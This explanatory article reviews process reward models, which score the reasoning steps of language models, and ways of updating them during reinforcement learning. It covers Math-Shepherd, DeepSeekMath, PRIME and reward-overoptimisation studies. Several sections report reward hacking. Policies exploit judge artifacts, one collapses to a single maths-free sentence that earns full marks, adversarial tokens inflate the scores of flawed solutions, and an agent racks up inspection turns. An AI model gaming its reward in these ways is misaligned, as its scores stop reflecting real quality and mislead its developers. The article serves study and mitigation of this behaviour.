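# Updating AI judges of reasoning steps while the models they grade are trained

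## What is a step judge, and how can it be kept current?

A step judge, usually called a process reward model (PRM), is a model that scores the individual steps of another model's written reasoning. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempts at a problem, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. When the scores serve as rewards, the model being graded keeps changing in response to them. A judge that graded well at the start of training may therefore grade badly by the end, so researchers have looked for ways to update it during training.

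### What an outcome label and a step label record

A baker makes three trays of eight rolls, sells two bags of five, and packs the remaining rolls in boxes of two. How many full boxes does she get? Suppose a language model writes:

1. Three trays of eight make 24 rolls.
2. Two bags of five hold 10 rolls.
3. 24 − 10 = 15, so 15 rolls remain.
4. 15 rolls fill 7 boxes of two, with one roll over. The answer is 7.

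The answer is right, because 14 rolls also fill 7 boxes, but step 3 is wrong. An outcome label is one mark for the whole attempt, here the result of comparing the final answer with a reference, and it comes out as "correct". Step labels give each step its own mark, and step 3 gets a bad one. A solution like this is unsound but right: it reaches the correct answer through at least one faulty step. (With boxes of five, the same slip would have changed the answer from 2 to 3. The outcome label would then be "incorrect", with no hint of which step to blame.)

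Step 4 is hard to label. It follows from step 3, since fifteen rolls do fill seven boxes, but it rests on a false number. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling only the position of the first faulty step, because the meaning of "correct" becomes ambiguous after it. In a solution of T steps, that position is a number from 1 to T, or T + 1 if there is no fault. For the baker it is 3. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first "major mistake", which they defined as a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers then marked that step and every later one as incorrect.

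### How scores change the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, one complete attempt it samples is a rollout, and the score given to a rollout or one of its steps is the reward. In policy-gradient training, the policy generates several rollouts for the same problem. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely, regardless of why they received those scores.

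*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to training language models on human preferences. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the mean of the other attempts' rewards. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one is 0.75 above the mean of all four and 1 above the mean of the other three. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the difference is modest in practice at reasonable group sizes.

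The same procedure can use a score for each step. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, the judge scores the end of every step, the procedure normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token (a word or a fragment of one) receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. An outcome reward would make every token of the baker's solution more likely, including "24 − 10 = 15", provided some other attempts in the group had failed. A step judge that caught the error would give step 3 a low score, which would tend to make that line less likely. The low score would also reduce the sums for steps 1 and 2, since they include the score for step 3.

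Step scores may give better-targeted feedback, but they have drawbacks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to collect but sparse, and process rewards as denser but harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

### Judges that give a number and judges that write

Some step judges read a solution and output a number for each step. Surveys call these judges discriminative. The developer trains the model as a classifier, and its score is the probability it assigns to "this step is good". Generative judges write a critique of each step before giving a verdict on it. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits GenPRM, a judge from 2025, with introducing this style for process rewards. Other judges combine the two, with one output for the score and another for the critique. Wu (2025) calls these semi-scalar in *Sailing by the Stars*.

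*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes discriminative judges as lightweight but narrow in domain, and generative judges as easier to interpret and adapt. The two kinds can also be updated differently. A discriminative judge, which outputs a number, learns by fitting labels, while a generative judge, which writes its verdict, can also learn by reinforcement. The developer samples several written verdicts on one solution and rewards those that agree with something already known about that solution. The judge then becomes a second policy, with its own reward that it may learn to exploit.

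### Where the labels come from

The obvious source of step labels is people. Uesato and colleagues ended up with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, after discarding about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled collection, has 800,000 step labels. *DeepSeekMath* reports that approximately 20% of PRM800K's annotations are wrong, but it cites a comment on the dataset's issue tracker, which is weak evidence for such an important figure.

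Monte Carlo estimation replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took a solution up to a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it eight times. They then checked each ending against the reference answer. Their soft label is a frequency:

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) ÷ (continuations sampled)

Their hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If six of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their judge on the hard labels because they fitted a standard language-model pipeline. The method gave them about 170,000 annotated solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 for MATH, a set of harder competition problems, without anyone marking steps by hand. *SCAN* (2025) points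 out that such a label measures the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer rather than the soundness of the step. For example, most continuations from "15 rolls remain" would end at 7.

A developer can also train a step judge on outcome labels alone. Uesato and colleagues trained one of their judges by giving every step the final answer's label, so the judge learned to predict at each step the chance that the final answer would be correct. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME, a method from 2025, derives an implicit reward for each step from outcome labels and updates the judge on the policy's rollouts.

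A newer design looks more like step marking. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generative judge reasons about a solution, writes a verdict on each step, and then writes an overall verdict. Training with GRPO rewards only the overall verdict, so the step verdicts get no direct supervision, even though they are what the developer wants to use afterwards. The design relies on the assumption that a judge cannot predict outcomes well without tracking which steps are valid. That must often be true, but it fails on the baker's solution if "correct" means that the final answer matches. A judge that spots the slip and rejects the solution gets no reward, while a judge that misses the slip and accepts the solution is rewarded.

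### The early results

Research on process supervision for language models began with human labels and moved quickly to automatic ones. Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K and found similar rates of wrong final answers but larger differences in the reasoning. They wanted reasoning that people could check, partly because systems might reach attractive results by deceptive means, so they counted faulty steps among the solutions with correct answers. In models that started from a handful of worked examples, 12.4% of those solutions had a faulty step after reinforcement learning on final answers, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning against a judge trained on outcome labels. These figures are averages over raters who disagreed considerably. The first ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 2.6% to 8.4%, depending on whether both raters or just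 one had to see an error.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* released PRM800K and found a clear advantage for process supervision on MATH. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K had hidden this advantage because its problems take fewer steps. Their own step judge, trained on automatic labels and used as a reward, raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using an outcome judge instead gave 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step judge added about two percentage points over the outcome judge on each benchmark.

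An updated judge may learn something about steps even if it is trained only on final answers. In an early experiment on the GSM8K dataset, Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of their outcome-trained judges agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels used in training. The result surprised the researchers, who cautioned that it might be specific to GSM8K.

### Why a judge goes out of date

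Distribution shift is the growing difference between the text a judge learned from and the text the policy now writes. *DeepSeekMath* shows indirectly how it builds up by comparing a policy trained on samples from the model it started as with one trained on fresh samples from the current policy. The two performed about equally at first, but the one trained on fresh samples later did much better. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the current policy's samples are almost the same as the starting model's early in training but differ more later. The comparison concerns the policy's training data, but a judge trained on the starting model's solutions faces the same drift.

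Shift alone would make a judge's errors more frequent without favouring any particular kind. Reinforcement learning also selects for errors that raise the score. If the judge overrates some kind of step, attempts containing it score above their group's average and become more common, whether or not they are good. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how policies trained directly on a step judge's output can exploit systematic artifacts in it, raising the score without improving the reasoning. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. An overrated input is a step or solution that scores well although it is bad by the standard the judge should apply.

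Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Write J₁(π) for the expected reward of a policy π under the true standard and J₂(π) for its expected reward under the stand-in, or proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that moving from π′ to π improves the proxy score and worsens the true one. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a reversal. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

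Over the set of all policies that may act at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. An imperfect judge is therefore hackable in principle, however recently it was updated. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since it counts a judge as hackable if any change of policy would raise the judge's reward while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change. At best, an update can correct the judge's scores on overrated inputs within the policy's reach before the policy settles on them.

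### Three ways to update, and one question

A refresh retrains the judge on recent rollouts while the policy is still in training. The practice dates from the field's earliest work. Uesato and colleagues retrained the judge after every round in some runs and kept it fixed in others, where preliminary experiments had shown no significant difference from retraining. *DeepSeekMath* made the refresh an explicit part of its method because an old judge may no longer suffice for the current policy. It builds new training data for the judge from the policy's samples and mixes in 10% of historical data. It also resets the reference model, an earlier copy of the policy that a penalty keeps the current policy close to, and this gives the policy a new starting point from which to drift.

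In adversarial search, a researcher optimises for inputs that the judge scores higher than they deserve, for instance by rewriting a bad solution until its score rises, rather than waiting for the policy to find such exploits. The researcher then adds these inputs to the judge's training data as bad examples.

Joint training updates the policy and the judge alternately or simultaneously, training each on the other's current output. V and colleagues list RL Tango, a 2025 method that trains a generator and a verifier together by reinforcement learning. The judge no longer lags a whole round behind the policy, but both models now change during training.

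These methods determine which solutions the judge sees next, but not where the labels for the update come from. People are too slow to label so many solutions. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 attempts at each, so a single pass yields some 9.2 million solutions, compared with the 1,560 that Uesato and colleagues had people mark. Monte Carlo labels scale better, but generating eight continuations for every step of every solution takes a lot of computation, and a reference answer is still needed to check how each continuation ends. Outcome labels take little extra work where a reference answer exists, and the judge's training data in *DeepSeekMath* relies on a rule that checks the final answer.

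Updating a judge on such labels can correct it if it has begun to overrate a new style of wrong answer. But the baker's solution goes back into the training data marked "correct", despite its arithmetic error. To learn that "24 − 10 = 15" is an error, the judge needs other solutions in which the same kind of mistake led to a wrong answer.

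## What happens when the judge stays fixed?

A policy that trains against a fixed judge often improves for a while and then gets worse, even as the judge's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for reward models that score whole answers. Human grading at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced the human graders with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models.

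The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score was roughly

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α sets how quickly quality improves at first and β how soon the improvement gives out. The slope reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). Past that distance, further training lowers the gold score even though the smaller model's score goes on rising. Bigger reward models had a lower β, so their peaks came later. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

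*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern with a step judge used to train an agent, a model that acts over many turns. With a judge trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's step scores on validation data kept rising while its success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several judges on different parts of the data, hoping that one would catch errors another missed. The scores from all the judges rose together, which suggests that the judges missed the same errors.

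### Testing published judges to breaking point

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available step judges for mathematics without updating any of them: two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork judges estimate the chance of eventual success at each step, so the researchers scored each solution by its last step's estimate. The Qwen judge looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

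The first tests used edited versions of existing solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked where the reasoning goes wrong. The language model GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit. Four of them (rewording, lengthening, shortening and reordering within a step) leave the mathematics unchanged, and none of these moved either 7-billion-parameter judge's average score by more than 0.04. Edits that damage the logic had very uneven effects. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer answered it, lowered the average score by 0.85 with Qwen's judge and 0.45 with Skywork's. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15, though how much it should fall is debatable, since the assumption in the published example doesn't affect the calculation that follows. Deleting the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 with Qwen's judge and 0.20 with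 Skywork's.

A further test paired solutions with unrelated questions, but its results are hard to use because the main text and appendix disagree. The main text describes heavy penalties from Skywork's judge and almost none from Qwen's, while the appendix averages show a larger penalty from Qwen's judge (0.32) than from Skywork's (0.20).

Tiwari and colleagues next tested whether added tokens could raise a judge's score for flawed work. They took eight flawed attempts at problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. They added a short run of tokens to each attempt and used the judge's gradients to adjust those tokens to raise the score. The search started with blends of many tokens and gradually forced each blend towards a single real token. With 100 added tokens, the small Skywork judge's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954.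 The same tokens raised the score for eight flawed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, which the search had not used, from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork judge's score rose much less, from 0.287 to 0.352 at best. The search failed against Qwen's judge, whose score ended below its starting value of 0.658. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this failure to taking the lowest step score as the overall score, since raising one step's score can lower another's.

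Such a search needs access to the judge's parameters, and its output does not read like natural text. A policy in training receives only scores. To test whether ordinary reinforcement learning would find the same weaknesses, the researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using the judge's score as the only reward. Against the small Skywork judge, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. Against Qwen's judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one introductory sentence with no mathematics and stop. The judge checks for errors, and this sentence had none, so it received full marks.

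Training with Skywork's judge raised the average score the judge gave the policy's attempts at AIME 2025 problems from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's attempts while keeping the mathematical content, the average fell to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style, and the remaining 0.226 to content because it survived the rewording. The content portion need not reflect better reasoning, since wrong mathematics can also score well and accuracy on the training problems hardly moved.

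### Stale, or wrong from the start

A fixed judge can fail in two ways that need different repairs. It is stale if it graded the starting policy's attempts accurately but grades the current policy's badly. It was wrong from the start if it overrated steps that the starting policy wrote, such as the baker's "24 − 10 = 15". New rollouts with accurate labels can repair a stale judge, but new labels from a faulty source will repeat the original mistake.

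Gao and colleagues drew a similar line in their analysis. They mostly blame the fall after the peak, the β term, on distribution shift. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may go on favouring length well past the point where it helps. Part of the α term reflects a different problem, which is noise in the scores. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When a policy selects for high scores, the share of the gain that is real is

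Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

or one half if the two variances are equal. Noise of this kind wastes effort, but it never makes the true score fall.

They then worked out what retraining should do. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal stretches and train a new reward model before each one, the formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the formula and does not change α. The peak moves to k times its old distance, so four rounds would let the policy move four times as far before its quality declined. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once each round covers a very short distance.

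A later experiment broadly supports this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the training over several rounds, each time fitting the reward model to all the preference data collected so far and restarting the policy from the same initial model. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round, though by less each time. In both studies, the new labels came from the same model that produced the gold scores, which were treated as the truth, so neither study could show what happens when the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and what people actually want as another source of error that their set-up leaves out.

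Another option is to collect more labels before training, but the gain grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Doubling the useful K therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. Its derivation assumes that the pairs to be labelled carry no information about the rewards. Refreshing the judge during training breaks that assumption, because earlier rewards have shaped the attempts being labelled, so each label may produce a larger gain.

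*Reward Under Attack* provides good evidence that the judges in its runs were wrong from the start on these problems. Before any optimisation, Qwen's judge gave the eight flawed AIME 2024 attempts an average of 0.658, although it gave flawed attempts at the 2025 problems only 0.287. The small Skywork judge is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it gave the untrained policy 0.246 on a competition where that policy almost never succeeds.

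The choice of problems made this worse, because in nearly every group of attempts that GRPO compared, all the attempts failed. A good step judge could still reward the failures that came closer to a solution. But with almost no correct attempts to learn from, the policy learned any errors the judge made in ranking the failures. An easier set of problems, a stronger policy or an added outcome reward might have given a less dramatic result.

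The rewording test also suggests that a fixed judge goes stale. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork judge's scores by only 0.02 on average, but rewording the trained policy's attempts lowered the smaller judge's scores by 0.169. The policy seems to have learned to exploit a dependence on style that had little effect on the scores of ordinary solutions. The comparison is loose because the judges differ in size and the test did not reword the untrained policy's attempts as a control. A cleaner experiment would measure one judge's accuracy on step labels for attempts from the beginning and end of training. It would also repeat the run with an updated judge, a comparison included in the PRIME and RL Tango experiments.

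Some failures come from how the training procedure combines scores, and retraining the judge may be the wrong fix for them. *Stop Summation* (2025) examined the summed step scores that *DeepSeekMath* uses. Steps that only talk about the problem became more frequent, and steps that attempt a solution and might be wrong became rarer. Subtracting an average from each step's score penalised attempts with many steps, and the policy learned to put everything into one very long step. In another case it wrote irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all. Policies trained against the judges in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which need no step labels, also ended up writing a single step. The collapse against Qwen's judge is partly this kind of failure, since the lowest score in a one-step solution is the score of that step. Retraining on outcome labels would probably teach a judge that an attempt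 with no answer is bad, but a rule that gives such attempts no reward would be simpler.

### Turning the judge down

A developer who doubts the judge can also give it less influence. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks, then tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. The four types of training task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and "Fine Cut", which involves adding sound and transitions and takes by far the most turns.

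The step judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model working from written rules. It read each turn three times and gave it −1, 0 or +1, or abstained. The outcome score came from fixed formulas, a different model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), or both, depending on the task type. For each turn, the training signal was

outcome advantage + λ × step advantage,

where an advantage is a score relative to those of other attempts at the same task. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then faded it out, following 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³ at update u, so that it was already down to 0.0625 at update 25 and reached zero at update 30.

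With λ fixed, the step scores continued to climb after update 30 while the outcome score declined. The final models compare as follows.

| Training | Score, all tasks | Score, choosing shots | Score, Fine Cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
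| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, faded out | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

At the fixed weight, the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. It was worse at choosing shots than the untrained model, and scored barely above the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every candidate. Fading out the step scores avoided most of this damage and gave the best overall result.

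The judge's rules help explain what happened. A turn earned +1 for new information relevant to the task, among other things. The rule against repetition applied only when the agent issued the exact same command and got the same output three turns in a row, and there was evidence that the work was redundant. The published summary of the rules includes no penalty for using up turns. An agent that kept finding something new to inspect could therefore keep collecting points. Rewarding inspection was useful early in training, since the untrained model looked at no images in 7.4% of its attempts. The rules had the same gap from the start, but it did little harm until the policy changed. Retraining a judge on new turns graded by those rules would have preserved the gap.

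Fine Cut is the exception, because step scores helped there even at the fixed weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix good and bad turns, which a single outcome score cannot separate. In the untrained model's Fine Cut attempts, the judge marked 16.7% of turns as positive and 35.8% as negative, compared with at most 12.4% negative on the other task types. The explanation is plausible, but its evidence comes from the judge whose scores are in question, and the outcome score for Fine Cut comes entirely from another model.

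Fading requires far fewer resources than retraining a judge, but it needs an outcome reward that can take over, and someone has to decide when the judge has stopped being useful. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after looking at the curves from the fixed-weight run, and they trained each version with only one random seed. They didn't test an updated judge, so the study shows that fading can work, but not that it works better than updating the judge. Once λ reaches zero, the reward doesn't distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning.

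The weight given to step scores still matters when training also uses an outcome reward. *Stop Summation* recommends combining step scores with rewards based on verified answers, but when its researchers doubled the step scores in that mixture, the run collapsed at training step 365.

DeepSeek eventually stopped using a judge model for reasoning tasks. Less than a year after *DeepSeekMath* described how to refresh a step judge, the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose technical report lists process reward models among the approaches that failed early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarises the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", according to the report,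 and retraining the judge requires a separate pipeline. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first stage of the project, DeepSeek instead used rules that checked the answer and its format.

The report's "inevitably" is stronger than the later evidence supports, since step scores helped Zhao and colleagues' agent when the researchers stopped using them in time. The claim was also a judgement about one company's early experiments, made before much of the work on joint training. DeepSeek still used learned rewards for general questions, where no rule can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models trained on ranked responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

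## How is a judge refreshed from the policy's own attempts?

DeepSeek objected to step judges partly because retraining one takes a separate pipeline. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, PRIME, that removes most of that pipeline. PRIME's judge learns only from the attempts and outcome labels that reinforcement learning already produces. It is updated on every batch of attempts, so it is never more than one batch behind the policy. *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, retrained its judge between long rounds of policy training.

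### A score from two probabilities

PRIME's judge is an ordinary language model that predicts the next token and has no separate output for scores. Its rewards are "implicit", because the training procedure derives them by comparing the judge's predictions with those of a second, frozen language model, the reference. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this design. The reward for a single token is

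r(y_t) = β log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) ÷ π_ref(y_t | y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it, including the problem. The judge is π_φ, with adjustable parameters φ, and the reference is π_ref. The constant β sets the scale, and Cui and colleagues used 0.05. A token gets a positive reward if it is more probable under the judge than under the reference, and a negative one if it is less probable.

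The judge's score for a whole attempt, r(y), is the sum of its token rewards. Training fits this sum to the outcome label r_o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, using the cross-entropy loss

L = −[r_o log σ(r(y)) + (1 − r_o) log(1 − σ(r(y)))].

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. The loss contains no step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further improvement from adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd*. That result may not hold for human labels, because *Math-Shepherd* also derives its step labels from final answers.

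### One training step

Cui and colleagues began with three copies of one model, which served as the policy, the judge and the reference. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on 230,000 worked examples. Because the judge and the reference started out identical, every token had a reward of zero at first, and everything the judge later learned about correct answers came from the policy's attempts. Each training step then went as follows:

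1. The policy writes four attempts at each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the attempts. In mathematics, an attempt gets 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In programming, it gets the share of tests that its code passes.
3. The procedure discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, keeping those with an average result between 0.2 and 0.8. For a mathematics problem with four attempts, this means one, two or three correct answers.
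4. The judge and the reference process the remaining attempts, which gives a reward for every token.
5. The judge learns from the same attempts and their outcome labels, using the loss above.
6. The policy learns from the outcome labels and the token rewards from step 4. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move it.

The filter in step 3 made training steadier and gave the judge a better balance of correct and incorrect attempts. In *Reward Under Attack*, nearly every group contained only failed attempts, which helped cause the collapses. PRIME would drop the problems that produced those groups from the batch.

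### An example with three tokens

If an answer has three tokens, and the judge gives them 2, 1 and 0.5 times the probability that the reference does, their rewards with β = 0.05 are about 0.035, 0 and −0.035. The total is 0, so the judge predicts a 50% chance that the answer is correct.

If the answer is correct, the slope of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability is −β(1 − σ(r(y))), or −0.05 × 0.5 = −0.025. This slope is the same for all three tokens, so the update pushes their log-probabilities up equally, even for the token with a negative reward. If the answer is incorrect, the update pushes all three down equally. A single attempt therefore gives the judge no information about which tokens helped or hurt.

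The judge learns to reward tokens differently by generalising across attempts. If a line appears equally often in correct and incorrect attempts, its upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. If it appears mostly in incorrect attempts, it receives more downward pushes and its reward falls. The judge can learn something useful about steps this way, but it learns how they correlate with final answers. In the baker's problem from the first section, the incorrect line "24 − 10 = 15" usually comes before the correct answer of 7 boxes, so the pushes on it are mostly upward.

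Longer answers give the judge even more ways to distribute the same total reward across tokens without changing the loss. Predicting a 90% chance of success requires a total reward of about 2.2, so with β = 0.05 the log-ratios must add up to about 44. The worked examples used for fine-tuning averaged 1,390 tokens. At that length, the judge could reach 44 by making every token about 3% more probable than the reference does. It could also make just ten tokens about 80 times as probable, provided the reference had given them low enough probabilities. The loss on this attempt would be the same either way, but the policy would receive very different signals.

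### How the scores reach the policy

PRIME combines token rewards with outcome labels in a single advantage. Without discounting of later tokens, the advantage for token t is

A_t = Σ_{s≥t} [r(y_s) − b_p] + [r_o(y) − b_o],

where b_o is the average outcome of the other attempts at the same problem and b_p is their average token reward. Both parts use the leave-one-out comparison from RLOO. Cui and colleagues calculate the two parts separately because mixing the raw values can make training unstable.

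If we ignore the baseline b_p, the process part for the three tokens in the example is 0, −0.035 and −0.035. The first token has the highest reward, but its advantage also includes the rewards of the later tokens, which cancel it out. These values are much smaller than the outcome part, which is 1 for the only correct attempt among four. In a long answer, the process part can exceed the outcome part, since the token rewards must total 2.2 for a 90% prediction.

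The sum from token t onwards also equals r(y) − v_t, where r(y) is the judge's score for the whole attempt and v_t is the total reward of the tokens before t. Only v_t varies from one token to the next.

An experiment in the paper comes close to testing these two terms separately. With outcome rewards alone, the simple policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE averaged 36.0 across seven benchmarks. Subtracting v_t from the outcome reward, which uses the judge as a baseline, gave 36.6, and using the full sum of token rewards gave 37.8. The last two versions differ only in r(y), so more of the gain came with this learned score for the whole attempt than with v_t, the term that distinguishes one token from another. Chance could explain differences this small, but they are a reason for caution about crediting PRIME's gains to better feedback on steps. A score for the whole attempt can still help, because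 it separates attempts that share the same outcome label.

Cui and colleagues also interpret PRIME as potential-based reward shaping, an established technique that adds the change in a quantity called the potential to the reward at every step. This can speed up learning, and the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the potential ends at the same value in every attempt. In PRIME it ends at r(y), which differs between attempts, so an answer that the judge overrates earns more total reward. The theory therefore does not rule out reward hacking, and preventing it depends on refreshing the judge.

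### What the policy gained

After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 across seven benchmarks in mathematics and programming, compared with a reported 36.9 for RLOO with outcome rewards alone. The 36.9 figure does not match the seven scores printed beside it, which average 38.1. If those scores are right, PRIME's lead was 2.9 points rather than 4.1. PRIME scored higher on six benchmarks and tied on AIME 2024, where each policy solved 6 of the 30 problems. When scores were averaged over sixteen attempts per problem, which reduces noise, PRIME led by 17.3% to 15.4% on AIME 2024 and by 49.2% to 43.8% on AMC, another set of competition problems.

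PRIME also reached the same outcome reward in 40% as many training steps. Each step took 680 seconds rather than 531, mainly because the judge had to be updated, but PRIME still reached that reward in about half the time. In a longer comparison of 800 rollout steps, it remained ahead by 3.7%. It also raised the benchmark average with other algorithms, from 36.1 to 37.8 with GRPO and from 35.8 to 39.4 with PPO, which usually trains a separate model to predict future reward.

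PRIME trains much faster than VinePPO, which estimates the value of intermediate steps by sampling new continuations, much as *Math-Shepherd* does for its labels. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 96 steps with each method. PRIME reached 18.8% on held-out problems in 1.22 hours, while VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.94 hours.

A larger judge brought no clear benefit. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, judges of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that larger fixed reward models could withstand more optimisation. Size may matter less when the judge is constantly refreshed, because it only has to grade what the policy currently writes. The experiment included no fixed judges of different sizes, so it cannot show whether refreshing explains the difference.

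### Fixed and refreshed judges compared

Cui and colleagues tested the refresh by comparing a fixed judge with a refreshed one. The fixed judge could not be a copy of the policy's initial model, because that would give every token a reward of zero, which amounts to training on outcomes alone. They therefore trained a separate judge, EurusPRM, on about 500,000 additional samples from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 model families, using only outcome labels. They kept EurusPRM fixed in one run and refreshed it in another. A third run used PRIME's default, a refreshed judge that starts as a copy of the policy's initial model.

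They tracked each judge's accuracy by pairing correct and incorrect attempts and checking whether r(y) separated them. The fixed judge started with high accuracy and gradually lost it as the policy changed, while the refreshed judges became more accurate. Refreshing EurusPRM also gave better training rewards and test results than leaving it fixed, so the decline in accuracy hurt the policy's performance.

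The default judge did best, even though it was trained on none of the 500,000 extra samples. Cui and colleagues suggest that a judge trained only on the policy's own attempts suffers less from distribution shift. This is plausible, since the extra samples came from other models, but the experiment does not show whether the same number of samples from the starting policy would have helped. It does suggest that a developer can skip the separate training stage, which was one of the main burdens of using a step judge.

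The accuracy curve is good evidence that a fixed judge goes stale and that refreshing it repairs this. But the curve measures how well the judge separates right from wrong final answers, not sound from faulty steps. A judge that gave the baker's solution a high score would count as accurate. Cui and colleagues list "incorrect processes but correct answers" among the problems that outcome rewards may encourage. Uesato and colleagues counted such solutions for GSM8K, but Cui and colleagues report no similar count, so it is unclear whether PRIME makes them rarer.

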